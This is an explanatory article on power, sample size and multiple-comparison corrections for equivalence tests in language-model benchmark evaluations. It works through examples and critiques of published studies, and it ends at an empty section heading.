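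At the survey's median discordance rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula gives 1,855 questions. With that many, each one-sided test fails 20% of the time. The two tests never fail together, so the evaluator misses equivalence 40% of the time, and the power is 60%. Reaching 80% power takes about 2,570 questions.

Every figure in the tables needs to be about 39% larger. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, the corrected number at a margin of 2 points is about 1,640 questions, rather than the 1,184 in the table. The test set has 1,319 questions, so a developer using the table would wrongly conclude that it is large enough. Running the whole test set gives a power of only about 67%.

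The same mistake appears in teaching material. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power*, a page from a course on clinical trials, gives one formula for both equivalence and non-inferiority trials and uses the full β for both. BEBAC's *Sample Size Estimation for Equivalence Studies in a 2x2x2 Crossover Design*, a guide to planning drug studies, gives both versions of the formula and restricts *z*<sub>β</sub> to cases where the assumed difference is not zero. Setting the difference to zero in the *z*<sub>β</sub> version gives Singh's formula.

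Singh's figures are correct for a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, so a developer who only wants to rule out a drop in score can use them unchanged. The error also doesn't affect the estimates of how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, because it is the same in the paired and unpaired columns. At the median discordance rate, an unpaired test needs 4.2 times as many questions as a paired one.

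Singh also says that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than showing equivalence within it. For a difference test with 80% power to detect a true difference of 2 points, the usual formula gives

(1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 2,355

This is more than Singh's 1,855 but less than the correct 2,570, so the statement holds only for the mistaken figures. Lakens says equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than difference tests. In his figures for two separate groups, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes 176 people per group, and showing equivalence within 0.3 takes 191.

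### Discordance, not difficulty

The paired formula depends only on how often the two conditions disagree, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily need more questions. Singh illustrates this with compressed models, which typically disagreed with their originals on 14.0% of MMLU questions and 4.8% of GPQA questions. GPQA is harder, with a median accuracy of 37% against 49% on MMLU, but at a margin of 2 points its corrected requirement is only 1,040 questions, compared with about 3,000 for MMLU.

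The principle is sound, but this comparison exaggerates the benchmark's role. Singh's survey combines two sources, one covering mostly amateur compressions of models from 2023 and the other a company's newer compressions of Llama 3.1. The number of comparisons for each benchmark shows that all the MMLU results come from the older source and all the GPQA results from the newer one. Median discordance was 13.7% in the older source and 4.8% in the newer one, so cruder compression could explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks.

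MATH, a set of competition problems, is fairer to compare with GPQA because both sets of results come from the newer source. Its median discordance was 14.1%, so it needs about three times as many questions as GPQA. The number of questions needed can therefore depend heavily on the benchmark, even when the compression methods are similar.

The same principle applies when the randomness comes from training runs instead of items. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* examined 25 language models that differed only in their random starting point. On SST-2, a sentiment recognition test, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.5 points, and showing equivalence within 1 point would take five runs per method. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 6.1 points, and showing the same equivalence would take 636 runs per method.

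### Planning an evaluation

Once the margin is fixed, the evaluator needs a discordance rate. A published rate is only a rough guide, because the rate depends on what changed between the conditions. On GSM8K, compressed models in Singh's survey typically disagreed with their originals on 7.7% of questions. When Singh compared two compression methods with each other on the same benchmark, they disagreed on 17.7% to 29.4%. At those higher rates, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 3,780 to 6,290 questions, and Singh used 1,000.

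A pilot gives a better estimate of the discordance rate. Suppose the evaluator runs both prompts on 200 questions and the scores differ on 19, or 9.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%, so the evaluation may need from 1,320 to 3,070 questions. Planning on 9.5% risks choosing too few. It is safer to plan on the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval, which is 11.4% and gives about 2,440 questions.

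*Equivalence testing and run-count design* tested this precaution by simulation, using 1,000 image classifiers trained in the same way from different random seeds. Each simulated study began with a pilot of five runs per method, used the result to choose the number of further runs, and tested for equivalence on those further runs alone. The true difference was zero. When the number of further runs was based on the pilot variance, the studies showed equivalence 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Using the upper 80% bound on the variance raised this to 80%, and the average total number of runs rose from 34 to 50. With a tighter margin, the same change raised the success rate from 60% to 78%.

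The evaluator should also allow for a small true difference. Penn State calls the assumption of zero difference optimistic, and BEBAC advises against relying on it. BEBAC's examples assume that a new drug reaches 95% of the old one's level in the blood, when the lowest acceptable level is 80%. On the logarithmic scale that drug studies use, that 5% shortfall is about a quarter of the margin. For the two prompts, a quarter of the margin is half a point. With a true difference of that size and a discordance rate of 11.4%, the evaluator needs about 3,180 questions. Testing several conditions at once can require a stricter significance level, which further increases the number of questions.

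If the items come in clusters, the evaluator multiplies the required number of items by the design effect. In the earlier example with ten paraphrases of each question, the design effect was 2.8, so the requirement rises from 2,034 items to about 5,700, or 570 different questions with ten paraphrases each. Adding paraphrases cannot make up for too few different questions. With 200 questions and the same intra-cluster correlation of 0.2, the standard error stays at or above 0.97 points however many paraphrases the evaluator writes, so the power at a 2-point margin never exceeds about 32%.

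The benchmark may contain fewer questions than the test requires, in which case repeated answers can help. If randomness accounts for half the variance between the two prompts, averaging five answers to each question under each prompt reduces the requirement from 2,034 questions to about 1,220, though the model must produce three times as many answers. Otherwise, Singh advises adding items, widening the margin before the run and reporting the one used, or reporting the difference with its interval without claiming equivalence.

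The formula also works for graded scores, such as marks out of ten, if the metric is an average over items. The evaluator replaces the discordance rate with the variance of the per-item differences, which they can estimate from the pilot. Some metrics, such as AUROC, are not averages over items. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen item of the kind it is meant to detect higher than a randomly chosen item of another kind.

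For these metrics, the evaluator can estimate power by simulation. One way is to draw items from the pilot with replacement until the sample reaches the planned size, swap the two conditions' results at random within each item so that the true difference is zero, and run the equivalence test. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, and the estimated power is the share of samples that pass. The evaluator should then alter the simulated scores so that the true difference equals the margin, and check that no more than about 5% of samples pass. If many more do, the test is unreliable for that metric, and adding items may not fix it.

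## What goes wrong when the test has too little power?

With too few items, an equivalence test cannot pass, even if the two conditions get identical scores. If the standard error exceeds the margin divided by 1.645, the 90% confidence interval is too wide to fit inside the margin. For a 2-point margin, the standard error must be below 1.22 points, which requires about 643 questions at the worked example's discordance rate of 9.5%.

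Getting just below the limit still leaves a low chance of showing equivalence. If the two prompts are truly equal, that chance is 6% with 700 questions, 32% with 1,000 and 61% with 1,500.

Suppose the evaluator runs only 500 questions, and the model gets 25 right only under prompt A and 22 right only under prompt B. Accuracy falls by 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from −2.86 to +1.66, so the equivalence test is correctly inconclusive. It would have been inconclusive even if the two counts had been equal. McNemar's difference test gives a p-value of 0.66, which many researchers would report as "no change". That report would be falsely reassuring, because if prompt B truly lowered accuracy by 2 points, a difference test on 500 questions would miss the drop about 70% of the time.

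### A law exam with 77 questions

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the entrance exam for US law schools. One set had 77 questions from an April 2025 exam, too recent to be in any model's training data, and another had 1,037 questions from ten other exams. Ku reworded the prompt, shuffled the answer options, switched off the models' reasoning before answering, and compared a model's first answer with the majority vote of five.

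Ku set a margin of 2 points but ran equivalence tests only on the larger set, because the 77 questions in the smaller set are too few for a margin that narrow. A single disagreement among 77 questions gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is already too large for that margin. Ku reported only difference tests on the smaller set. The table compares three of those results with the same comparisons on the larger set. The Llama model is a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

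| Comparison | Change on 77 questions | Change on 1,037 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning switched off | −5.2 points (p = 0.125) | −3.4 points (p < 0.001) |
| Small Llama model, answers shuffled | +11.7 points (p = 0.078) | −0.1 points (p = 1.00) |
| GPT-5, majority vote instead of first answer | 0.0 points (p = 1.00) | +1.7 points (p < 0.001) |

None of the changes was significant on 77 questions, and the p-values did not indicate which changes were real. On the larger set, switching off GPT-5's reasoning clearly lowered its accuracy and majority voting clearly raised it, while the Llama model's 11.7-point gain disappeared.

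Even 1,037 questions were too few for the two smallest models. When Ku shuffled the answers, the Llama model got 130 questions right only in the original order and 129 right only in the new one. Its two scores differed by just one question, but its results changed on 25% of the questions, so the standard error was 1.55 points and TOST could not have passed. The other small model's results changed on 30%. At these rates, 80% power would require roughly 5,300 to 6,400 questions. Ku reports that neither model passed any of the equivalence tests and attributes this to their greater variability. In the abstract, Ku still concludes from experiments on all eight models that prompts and answer order have no meaningful effect, but the data do not establish that for these two models.

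### Repairs that do not work

After an inconclusive equivalence test, an evaluator may fall back on the non-significant difference test. A careful reader will then ask whether that test had enough power. Some statistical software reports "observed power", the probability of a significant result if the true difference equaled the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment, and at least two journals that asked authors for them.

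Observed power adds no information, because the p-value completely determines it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, in which the estimate lies *z* standard errors from zero,

observed power = Φ(|*z*| − 1.96) + Φ(−|*z*| − 1.96)

A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower observed power. The 500-question evaluation has a p-value of 0.66 and an observed power of 7%, and the 2,000-question evaluation has a p-value of 0.47 and an observed power of 11%. An evaluator using this test can therefore never argue that a nonsignificant result had high observed power.

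Hoenig and Heisey also point out a contradiction in how people use observed power, which they call the "power approach paradox". Higher observed power always comes with a lower p-value, which is stronger evidence against "no change". Yet people who use observed power treat a higher value as stronger support for "no change".

Another version of the argument mistakenly treats the smallest difference that the test would probably have detected as an upper limit on the true difference. With 500 questions, the difference test has 80% power to detect a loss of about 3.8 points. Suppose that A alone had been right on 30 questions and B alone on 17. The difference would still not be significant (p = 0.058), but the 95% interval would include losses of up to 5.3 points. The 3.8-point figure depends only on the number of questions and the discordance rate, so it does not reflect the evidence of a loss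 in the data. Hoenig and Heisey give an example of a nonsignificant result whose 95% interval includes a value that the test had a 97% chance of detecting.

Some power calculations made after the data are in avoid these objections, as Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also points out. The evaluator can calculate the power to detect a 2-point loss at any time, because the margin does not come from the results. With 500 questions, that power is 31%, which is a good reason to distrust the non-significant result. However, high power would not have proved equivalence, as Schuirmann's analysis of the power approach showed.

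Calculations based on the observed difference can also help in planning. Kotawala, for example, uses one to check whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the gap between two models. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models this check adds no information beyond the test statistic, and does not use it to argue that two models are equal. For the two prompts, detecting a half-point fall would take about 29,800 questions. An evaluator can use that figure to plan the size of a future evaluation, but not to judge whether the fall is real.

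Researchers may also be tempted to widen the margin when a test has too little power. With 500 questions, a margin of 3 points would have turned the inconclusive result into a pass. In *MisconceptDialogue*, which had 530 dialogues in each tutoring condition, only 3 of 15 pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, but all 15 were at 10 points. In one typical comparison, the 90% interval extends about 4.2 points on either side of the estimate, so a result could pass at 5 points only if the observed difference was less than one point. Even if the two conditions were truly equal, the power was about 26%. At 10 points it was about 98%, but the test then allows a difference of almost 10 points between tutors. The paper reports results at both margins, so readers can see how many passes depend on the wider one.

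An evaluator could also leave the failed half of TOST out of the report. With 500 questions, the upper test succeeds (p = 0.03) and the lower test fails (p = 0.15). The evaluator can then say that prompt B is not better by 2 points or more, but the worry was that it might be worse. Leaving out the equivalence test is no better, because readers would see only the difference test's p-value of 0.66. And if the evaluator ran ten benchmarks, publishing only the ones that passed would hide that the tests on the others had too little power.

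### What to report instead

An accurate report for the 500-question evaluation would be "Accuracy was 0.6 points lower under prompt B (90% interval −2.86 to +1.66), which is inconclusive at a margin of 2 points." The evaluator can add that the difference test had 80% power to detect a loss of 3.8 points, as long as this is presented as a property of the design and not as a limit on the true loss. Zhang and Yang report this kind of figure for their negative results, along with the smallest effect that the data exclude.

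An inconclusive result does not show that the conditions differ. Schuirmann notes that after an inconclusive study of two drugs, a later study could still establish that they are equivalent. Comparisons with too little power are also common in public AI results.

The remedy for low power is more data, such as extra questions or repeated answers. The evaluator should fix the new total in advance, because testing after every batch and stopping at the first pass raises the chance of a false claim of equivalence. Some methods allow continual checking but require stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis of a leaderboard, one such method roughly doubled the threshold the test had to reach.

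### When the standard error is too small

Small samples can also produce the opposite error, a false claim of equivalence. TOST limits this risk to 5% only if the standard error is about right, and with few items the usual formula can greatly underestimate it.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions under both prompts and each question gets the same score both times. The usual standard error is then zero, so the result passes the equivalence test at any margin. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every sample drawn from these 50 questions also contains no disagreements.

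Fifty agreements are weak evidence that the prompts never disagree. If the true discordance rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no disagreement in 50 independent questions is (1 − *r*)<sup>50</sup>. This stays above 5% until *r* reaches 5.8%, so the data are compatible with any rate up to 5.8%. If prompt B were the one that was wrong in every disagreement, its score could be as much as 5.8 points lower.

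Suppose the model answers 2% of all questions correctly under prompt A but incorrectly under prompt B, and the reverse never happens. The true loss is then 2 points, which is large enough to matter. The chance that a sample of 50 questions includes none of the affected questions is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%. Whenever that happens, TOST with the usual formula would declare equivalence, so the rate of false equivalence claims is 36% instead of 5%.

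In Ku's data, GPT-5's majority vote on the 77 questions was right exactly when its first answer was right. The usual formula would have given a standard error of zero, so the two methods would have passed TOST even with a margin of 1 point. On the 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 answers and made none wrong, a gain of 1.7 points with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 2.4. Ku avoided a false finding of equivalence by not running TOST on the smaller set. But Ku also calls the gain on the larger set too small to matter because it is below 2 points, which the data do not show, since the interval extends above 2.

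### How often small-sample intervals fail

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations follows a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested what happens when there are few observations. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true accuracy, and counted how often each method's interval contained that accuracy.

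At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did poorly. When two models answered the same small set of questions, all the non-Bayesian methods tested fell well short of 95% coverage. Correlated questions, such as several about one passage, make the problem worse, and clustered standard errors did not fully correct it in small samples.

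Small evaluations are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues list a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, and a contract-understanding benchmark that cost about $2 million for 510 documents. They set no minimum number of questions for using the usual method safely, because it depends on the setting. For paired right-or-wrong scores, the number of questions whose score differs between the two conditions is a better guide to whether the method is safe than the total number of questions.

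### Exact and Bayesian remedies

For a single model's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximate method that works well with few questions. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, contains the true accuracy at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it tends to be too wide.

Clopper–Pearson bounds also provide a simple, cautious equivalence test for paired scores. The net loss in score from switching from prompt A to prompt B cannot exceed the share of questions that the model gets right only under A, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the loss. The same reasoning applies to gains. To show equivalence within 2 points at the 5% level, the evaluator needs 149 questions with no disagreements, or 236 with at most one in each direction.

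This method confirms some of Ku's results. When Ku shuffled the answers to the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 got three right only in the original order and two right only in the new one. The exact bounds are a loss of about 0.75 points and a gain of about 0.6, so the claim of equivalence within 2 points holds despite the small number of disagreements. However, the method does not account for losses and gains that cancel out. For the 2,000 questions in the worked example, it could rule out only losses of nearly 6 points or more. Newcombe's interval is a better choice when there are as many disagreements as in that example.

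A Bayesian analysis can start from the four possible outcomes for each question: right under both prompts, under A only, under B only, or under neither. A simple prior treats every combination of the four shares as equally plausible. Bowyer and colleagues use this prior for a different table with four cells. After 50 questions with no disagreements, the probability that the true difference exceeds *t* in either direction is

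P(|δ| > *t*) = (1 − *t*)<sup>53</sup>

For a 2-point margin this is 34%, so the probability that the prompts are equivalent is only 66%. The 90% interval of −4.3 to +4.3 points is narrower than the exact range of ±5.8 because the exact method allows for the worst case, in which all the disagreements go the same way.

The prior strongly affects the result when data are scarce. This one implies an expected disagreement rate of 50% between the two prompts, which is far too high for a minor rewording. A prior with an expected rate near zero would give a narrower interval, but it would also assume much of what the evaluator wants to show. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations give the Bayesian methods an advantage, because they draw the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods assume. In further simulations where the distributions differed, the Bayesian intervals generally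 still did at least as well as the usual ones. An evaluator with 50 questions should report the result under more than one prior.

### Equivalence from three runs

The standard error can also be too small in an evaluation with thousands of items if the analysis uses the wrong unit. Suppose an evaluator runs both prompts three times on the same 200 questions, and accuracy under B is lower by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 points. The average fall is 0.67 points, with a standard error of 0.17 from these three values. Having only three values raises the threshold for each one-sided test from 1.645 to 2.92, but the statistic for the lower test is 8.0, so the result still passes easily at a margin of 2 points.

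But all three runs used the same 200 questions, so their close agreement shows only that the model answers consistently, not how the prompts would compare on other questions. At a discordance rate of 9.5%, the standard error with 200 questions is about 2.2 points, far above the limit for a 2-point margin.

*The Deterministic Horizon* bases a claim of equivalence on average scores from three runs per condition. One experiment tested whether encouraging models to reason for longer would help them solve puzzles that require keeping track of many moves. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points across twelve models, and the paper found the results consistent with equivalence within 5 points.

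An appendix explains why this test is weak. The runs were not independent samples, because the temperature was zero and they differed only through small variations in how the computers processed the requests. A bootstrap would not have helped, because three values allow only ten different resamples. A resample consists entirely of the lowest value 1 time in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cutoff, so the lower end of a 95% interval is the lowest score. The paper says a paired test on individual puzzles would have been stronger and would have needed no more model calls, but the results for each puzzle had not been linked across conditions. It therefore calls its claim "suggestive".

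Ku's refusal to test 77 questions is the safer practice, because it leaves no verdict for others to quote without the caveat. *The Deterministic Horizon* marks its comparisons as equivalent in a table and puts the warning in the surrounding text. Its claim of equivalence is probably right. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, GPT-4o solved 28.3% without encouragement and 29.1% with it. At those rates, even an unpaired equivalence test with a 5-point margin would pass with about 630 puzzles per condition. The study ran 5,000 per condition, though that total includes easier puzzles. The paper kept every puzzle's result within each condition, so it could have run this test.

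## How does testing many conditions change the standard of proof?

An evaluator who wants to show that wording does not affect a model's accuracy would test several rewordings. *The Deterministic Horizon* compared two conditions in twelve models. Each extra equivalence test is another chance to wrongly declare two conditions equivalent.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example writes five variants of prompt A, labelled B to F, and runs them all on the same 2,000 questions with an equivalence margin of 2 points. The TOST p-values are 0.0021 for prompt C, 0.0060 for D, 0.0147 for B, 0.0190 for E and 0.0700 for F. Four of the five pass when each is tested separately at the 5% level. Whether that is enough evidence depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

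### How false claims accumulate

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a stated group of tests. For equivalence tests, a false rejection means declaring a condition equivalent when it truly differs by the margin or more. If all five variants really lowered accuracy by 2 points, each test would have a 5% chance of making this mistake. With independent tests, the chance of at least one mistake would be

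1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 22.6%

With ten tests it would be 40%, and with twenty 64%.

The five tests are not independent, because they all use the same results for prompt A. If the model does unusually badly on A by chance, every variant looks better by comparison than it is, and several tests may go wrong together. Because errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one error is lower than it would be if the tests were independent. If the estimated differences have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the familywise error rate is about 17%. It can never exceed 25%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. This rule is called the union bound.

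### Bonferroni's correction and Holm's rule

The Bonferroni correction applies the union bound. With *m* tests, it compares each p-value with α/*m*, so the separate risks add up to at most α. For the five variants, the threshold is 0.01, and only C and D pass. Each variant counts as one test because the two halves of TOST need no correction.

The statistician Sture Holm published a less wasteful rule in 1979, now often called Holm-Bonferroni. It has four steps:

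1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing.
3. If it passes, declare that condition equivalent and compare the next p-value with α/(*m* − 1).
4. Carry on, reducing the divisor by one each time. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, stop. That condition and all the later ones remain unproven.

| Prompt | TOST p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Equivalent by Bonferroni? | Equivalent by Holm? |
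|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0021 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.0060 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.0147 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Not shown | Yes |
| E | 0.0190 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Not shown | Yes |
| F | 0.0700 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | Not shown | Not shown |

Four variants count as equivalent under Holm's rule, two more than under Bonferroni's. Holm's rule can never give fewer than Bonferroni's, because its first threshold is the same and its later ones are more lenient.

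If D's p-value had been 0.0130 instead of 0.0060, it would have exceeded its threshold of 0.0125, and the stopping rule would have ended the procedure with only C declared equivalent. B and E would then have failed too, even though their own p-values were unchanged and below the thresholds in their rows.

Software usually reports Holm-adjusted p-values, which the reader compares with 0.05. It multiplies the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, then raises any result smaller than the one before it to match. The adjusted values here are 0.0105, 0.0240, 0.0441, 0.0441 and 0.0700. E's product is 0.0380, but its adjusted value is 0.0441 because E cannot pass unless B does.

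It may look as though the later, more lenient thresholds must let in extra errors. They do not, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the number of conditions that truly differ by the margin or more, and suppose that Holm's rule wrongly declares at least one of them equivalent. Call the step at which this first happens step *k*. The *k* − 1 earlier declarations were all correct, so there were at most *m* − *m*<sub>0</sub> of them. It follows that the divisor at step *k*, which is *m* − *k* + 1, is at least *m*<sub>0</sub>. The wrongly accepted condition therefore had a p-value of at most α/*m*<sub>0</sub>. By the union bound, the chance that any of the *m*<sub>0</sub> conditions produces a p-value that small is at most

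*m*<sub>0</sub> × α/*m*<sub>0</sub> = α

The proof never assumes that the tests are independent, so Holm's guarantee holds when every comparison shares a baseline, as the five variants do.

### Claiming that every condition is equivalent

Holm's rule lets an evaluator make claims about named conditions, such as "prompts B, C, D and E are each equivalent to A". A developer may prefer the simpler claim that none of the five rewordings changes accuracy by 2 points or more. That claim requires all five tests to pass at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple testing.

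As with the two halves of TOST, every test must pass before the evaluator can claim that the score is unchanged across all conditions. If that claim is false, at least one variant truly differs, and its test passes at most 5% of the time. The risk of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however many conditions there are. In the example, F has a p-value of 0.07, so the evaluator cannot make the claim.

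Neither standard is always stricter. If all five p-values had been 0.03, the evaluator could have claimed that every variant was equivalent, but Holm's rule would have allowed no claims, because 0.03 is above 0.01. The all-conditions claim can succeed here, even though it implies that each variant is equivalent, because an evaluator who commits to it can't report the variants that passed if another fails. Trying that claim first and falling back on Holm's rule can raise the error rate above 5%. With two conditions that both differ by exactly the margin, it could reach 7.5% under the least favourable dependence between the tests.

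It would also be misleading to drop F after seeing its result and report that "all four rewordings" passed, because any set of tests passes if the evaluator removes the failures. The evaluator may still report the four variants by name, because they passed Holm's rule.

The evaluator can also report how far the five variants might be from A. If F's standard error is about equal to B's, F's 90% interval extends to a difference of about 2.1 points. This is the largest bound among the five, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that every variant is within about 2.1 points of A. This bound needs no correction either, because it can be too low only if the bound for the variant with the largest true difference is also too low.

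The claim that the score is unchanged across all conditions becomes harder to establish as the number of conditions grows, even if the true scores are identical. With 2,034 questions, each test has 80% power. If the errors were independent, the chance that all tests pass would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, for five tests and 11% for ten. Comparing every condition with the same baseline raises these chances, because the tests then share the baseline's random error. With a correlation of 0.5, the chances are about 43% and 24%. A failure among ten tests is therefore weak evidence that any condition changes the score.

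### How correction can make "no difference" easier to claim

Correcting for many comparisons guards against false rejections. A false rejection is a false claim of sameness in an equivalence test and a false claim of change in a difference test. Correcting difference tests therefore leaves more comparisons non-significant, and a researcher who reads "not significant" as "the same" will conclude that more scores are unchanged simply because of the correction.

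If a variant truly lowers accuracy by 2 points, an uncorrected difference test on 2,000 questions would miss the loss 17% of the time. At Bonferroni's threshold for ten comparisons, the test would miss it 46% of the time. "No significant difference after Holm correction" is therefore weaker evidence that accuracy is unchanged than "no significant difference" without correction.

The problem appears in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, in which Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) measured how sensitive four older code-writing models are to the wording of 900 tasks. They replaced words in each task description with similar words, moving further from the original until the model produced a program that behaved differently. They then used ten measures to record how close this first failing description was to the original. Comparing all six pairs of models on each measure took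 60 paired difference tests. Twelve of these were significant after they applied Holm's rule separately within each measure.

Their appendix correctly describes the other results as insufficient evidence of a difference. But the main text marks them with "≈", as in "Codex ≈ Llama2", and counts it as agreement when other measures also show no significant difference. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, the p-value for Codex against Falcon was about 0.013 before correction and 0.077 after. The paper then says that ROUGE-L could not distinguish any of the models.

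The number of apparent ties depends on whether the researcher corrects for multiple testing and how they group the tests, even though the models' similarity stays the same. Recalculating from the published results gives 47 non-significant comparisons with no correction, 48 with Holm's rule applied within each measure, and 50 with all 60 tests in one family.

The sizes of the differences are even more revealing. On the measure that the paper considers most powerful, Codex and Falcon differ significantly, but by only 0.007, with a 90% interval from 0.005 to 0.008. Codex and Llama 2 get the "≈" sign although their estimated difference is 0.016, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.040. At a margin of 0.02, Codex and Falcon would be equivalent and the comparison of Codex with Llama 2 would be inconclusive. (The paper's average scores imply much larger gaps between these models than its table of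 tests does, so the figures illustrate the logic better than they describe the models.)

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using separate tests for difference and equivalence. The paper studies "decision models", which choose among permitted answers without writing any text, as cheap replacements for language models that grade work against a rubric. It compares one decision model, Jev, with three language models on nine sets of human-graded work, making 27 comparisons. Two judges count as "separated" if the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy excludes zero, and "at parity" if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. Any other result is inconclusive.

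Jev differed significantly from the language models in 8 comparisons and was at parity with them in 8, while 11 were inconclusive. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, only 4 of the 8 differences remained significant. One that did not was on HelpSteer2, a set of graded chatbot replies, where Jev scored 48.6% and Gemini 54.6%. Under Rao and Callison-Burch's definitions, losing significance does not put a comparison at parity, so a reader who equated the two would mistake this 6-point deficit for a tie.

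Rao and Callison-Burch are less strict in their summary, where they support the conclusion that decision models can often replace language models partly by counting how rarely the decision models are significantly worse. For example, a second decision model is "not significantly worse" in 22 of 27 comparisons. That count includes inconclusive results, and a stricter correction could only increase it. The 8 comparisons at parity are better evidence for Jev, although they chose the 5-point margin after the fact and did not correct the parity verdicts for multiple testing. If all 27 true differences were exactly 5 points and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false verdict of parity would be 75%.

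A safer label is "unresolved", which Kotawala gives to gaps that a benchmark is too small to detect reliably. On a public leaderboard, a Bonferroni correction raised the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14 out of 40, but it did not show that any of them were ties.

### An argument for leaving equivalence tests uncorrected

Liu and colleagues, who built simulated users to test companion chatbots, also judge difference and equivalence separately. They apply Holm's correction to families of difference tests but not to equivalence tests, because they say correcting those would be "lenient in the wrong direction".

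This is true of difference tests when the researcher hopes to find no difference, but the opposite is true of TOST, because correction makes an equivalence test stricter. Dividing α by five lowers each threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 and raises the matching confidence level from 90% to 98%, which gives a wider interval that is harder to fit inside the margin. For prompt B, the 98% interval runs from −2.10 to +1.10 points and no longer fits.

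The exemption could matter to one of the paper's main results. Liu and colleagues trained their larger simulator with and without explicit information about when a user should open up. They measured how much more the simulated user disclosed to a good companion than to a bad one, on a scale from −1 to +1. Removing the information changed this measure by −0.047, with a 95% interval from −0.170 to +0.070. They declare the two versions equivalent at a margin of 0.15. A normal approximation puts the TOST p-value at about 0.046, so the result would fail at any lower corrected threshold. Under Holm's rule, it could pass only if every other test in its family passed first. At their looser margin of 0.20, the p-value is about 0.006, so the result would pass even with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

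The paper also contains a correction that helps the researchers' case. The AI judge that analysed the conversations knew which kind of companion each simulated user had been talking to, which could have biased it. To check, Liu and colleagues reran the judge without that information for five models. For one model, a measure of how often the companion earned the user's trust shifted by −0.038, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to −0.009. Holm's rule multiplied the p-value for this shift by five, which made it non-significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge's knowledge does not explain their results.

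In this check, a significant shift would have counted against the study, so the correction made the study easier to defend. The paper's own rules exempt checks of its measuring instrument from correction for this reason, so using Holm's rule here looks inconsistent. A better argument from Liu and colleagues is that removing the information moved their measure of disclosure by at most 0.06, much less than the effects they report. They could have tested this claim about size with an equivalence test.

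Their standard for accepting a new simulator has a related weakness. They call a simulator "scale-stable" if none of the 12 chatbots shows a detectable change in score when the new simulator replaces the old one. Correcting the 12 difference tests would make this standard easier to meet, because it makes changes harder to detect. "No chatbot's score changes" is an all-conditions claim, so to support it they would need a margin for the score and 12 equivalence tests that all pass at the 5% level, with no correction.

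### What the stricter standard costs

To plan for a Bonferroni correction, the evaluator replaces α with α/*m* in the sample-size formula. For ten comparisons, the threshold is 0.005, its *z* value is 2.576 instead of 1.645, and the required number of items grows by a factor of

(2.576 + 1.282)² / (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 1.74

For the two prompts, the number of questions needed rises from 2,034 to about 3,530. With 2,000 questions, the power of each test would fall from 79% to 26%.

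The table compares this requirement with the one for the all-conditions claim. Both columns are based on 80% power, no true differences and the discordance rate from the worked example. The right-hand column also assumes independent errors, so a shared baseline would reduce its figures somewhat.

| Conditions compared with A | Questions needed for each condition to pass at Bonferroni's threshold | Questions needed for all conditions to pass at 5% |
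|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| 5 | 3,090 | 3,190 |
| 10 | 3,530 | 3,680 |
| 20 | 3,970 | 4,160 |

Claiming that the score is unchanged under every condition requires no correction for multiple tests, but it takes about as many questions as using the correction, because every test has to succeed at once. In both cases, the number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of conditions. Going from ten conditions to twenty adds only about an eighth to the number of questions, though the model must answer them under twice as many conditions.

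Holm's rule needs no more questions than Bonferroni's, as Kotawala also notes, and usually needs fewer. The reduction depends on how many other conditions pass, which the evaluator cannot know beforehand, so it is safer to plan with Bonferroni's threshold and analyse with Holm's rule. Kotawala calculates that difference tests for 40 comparisons need up to 2.11 times as many questions as a single test. For equivalence tests, the factor is about 2.16.

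### Deciding which tests belong together

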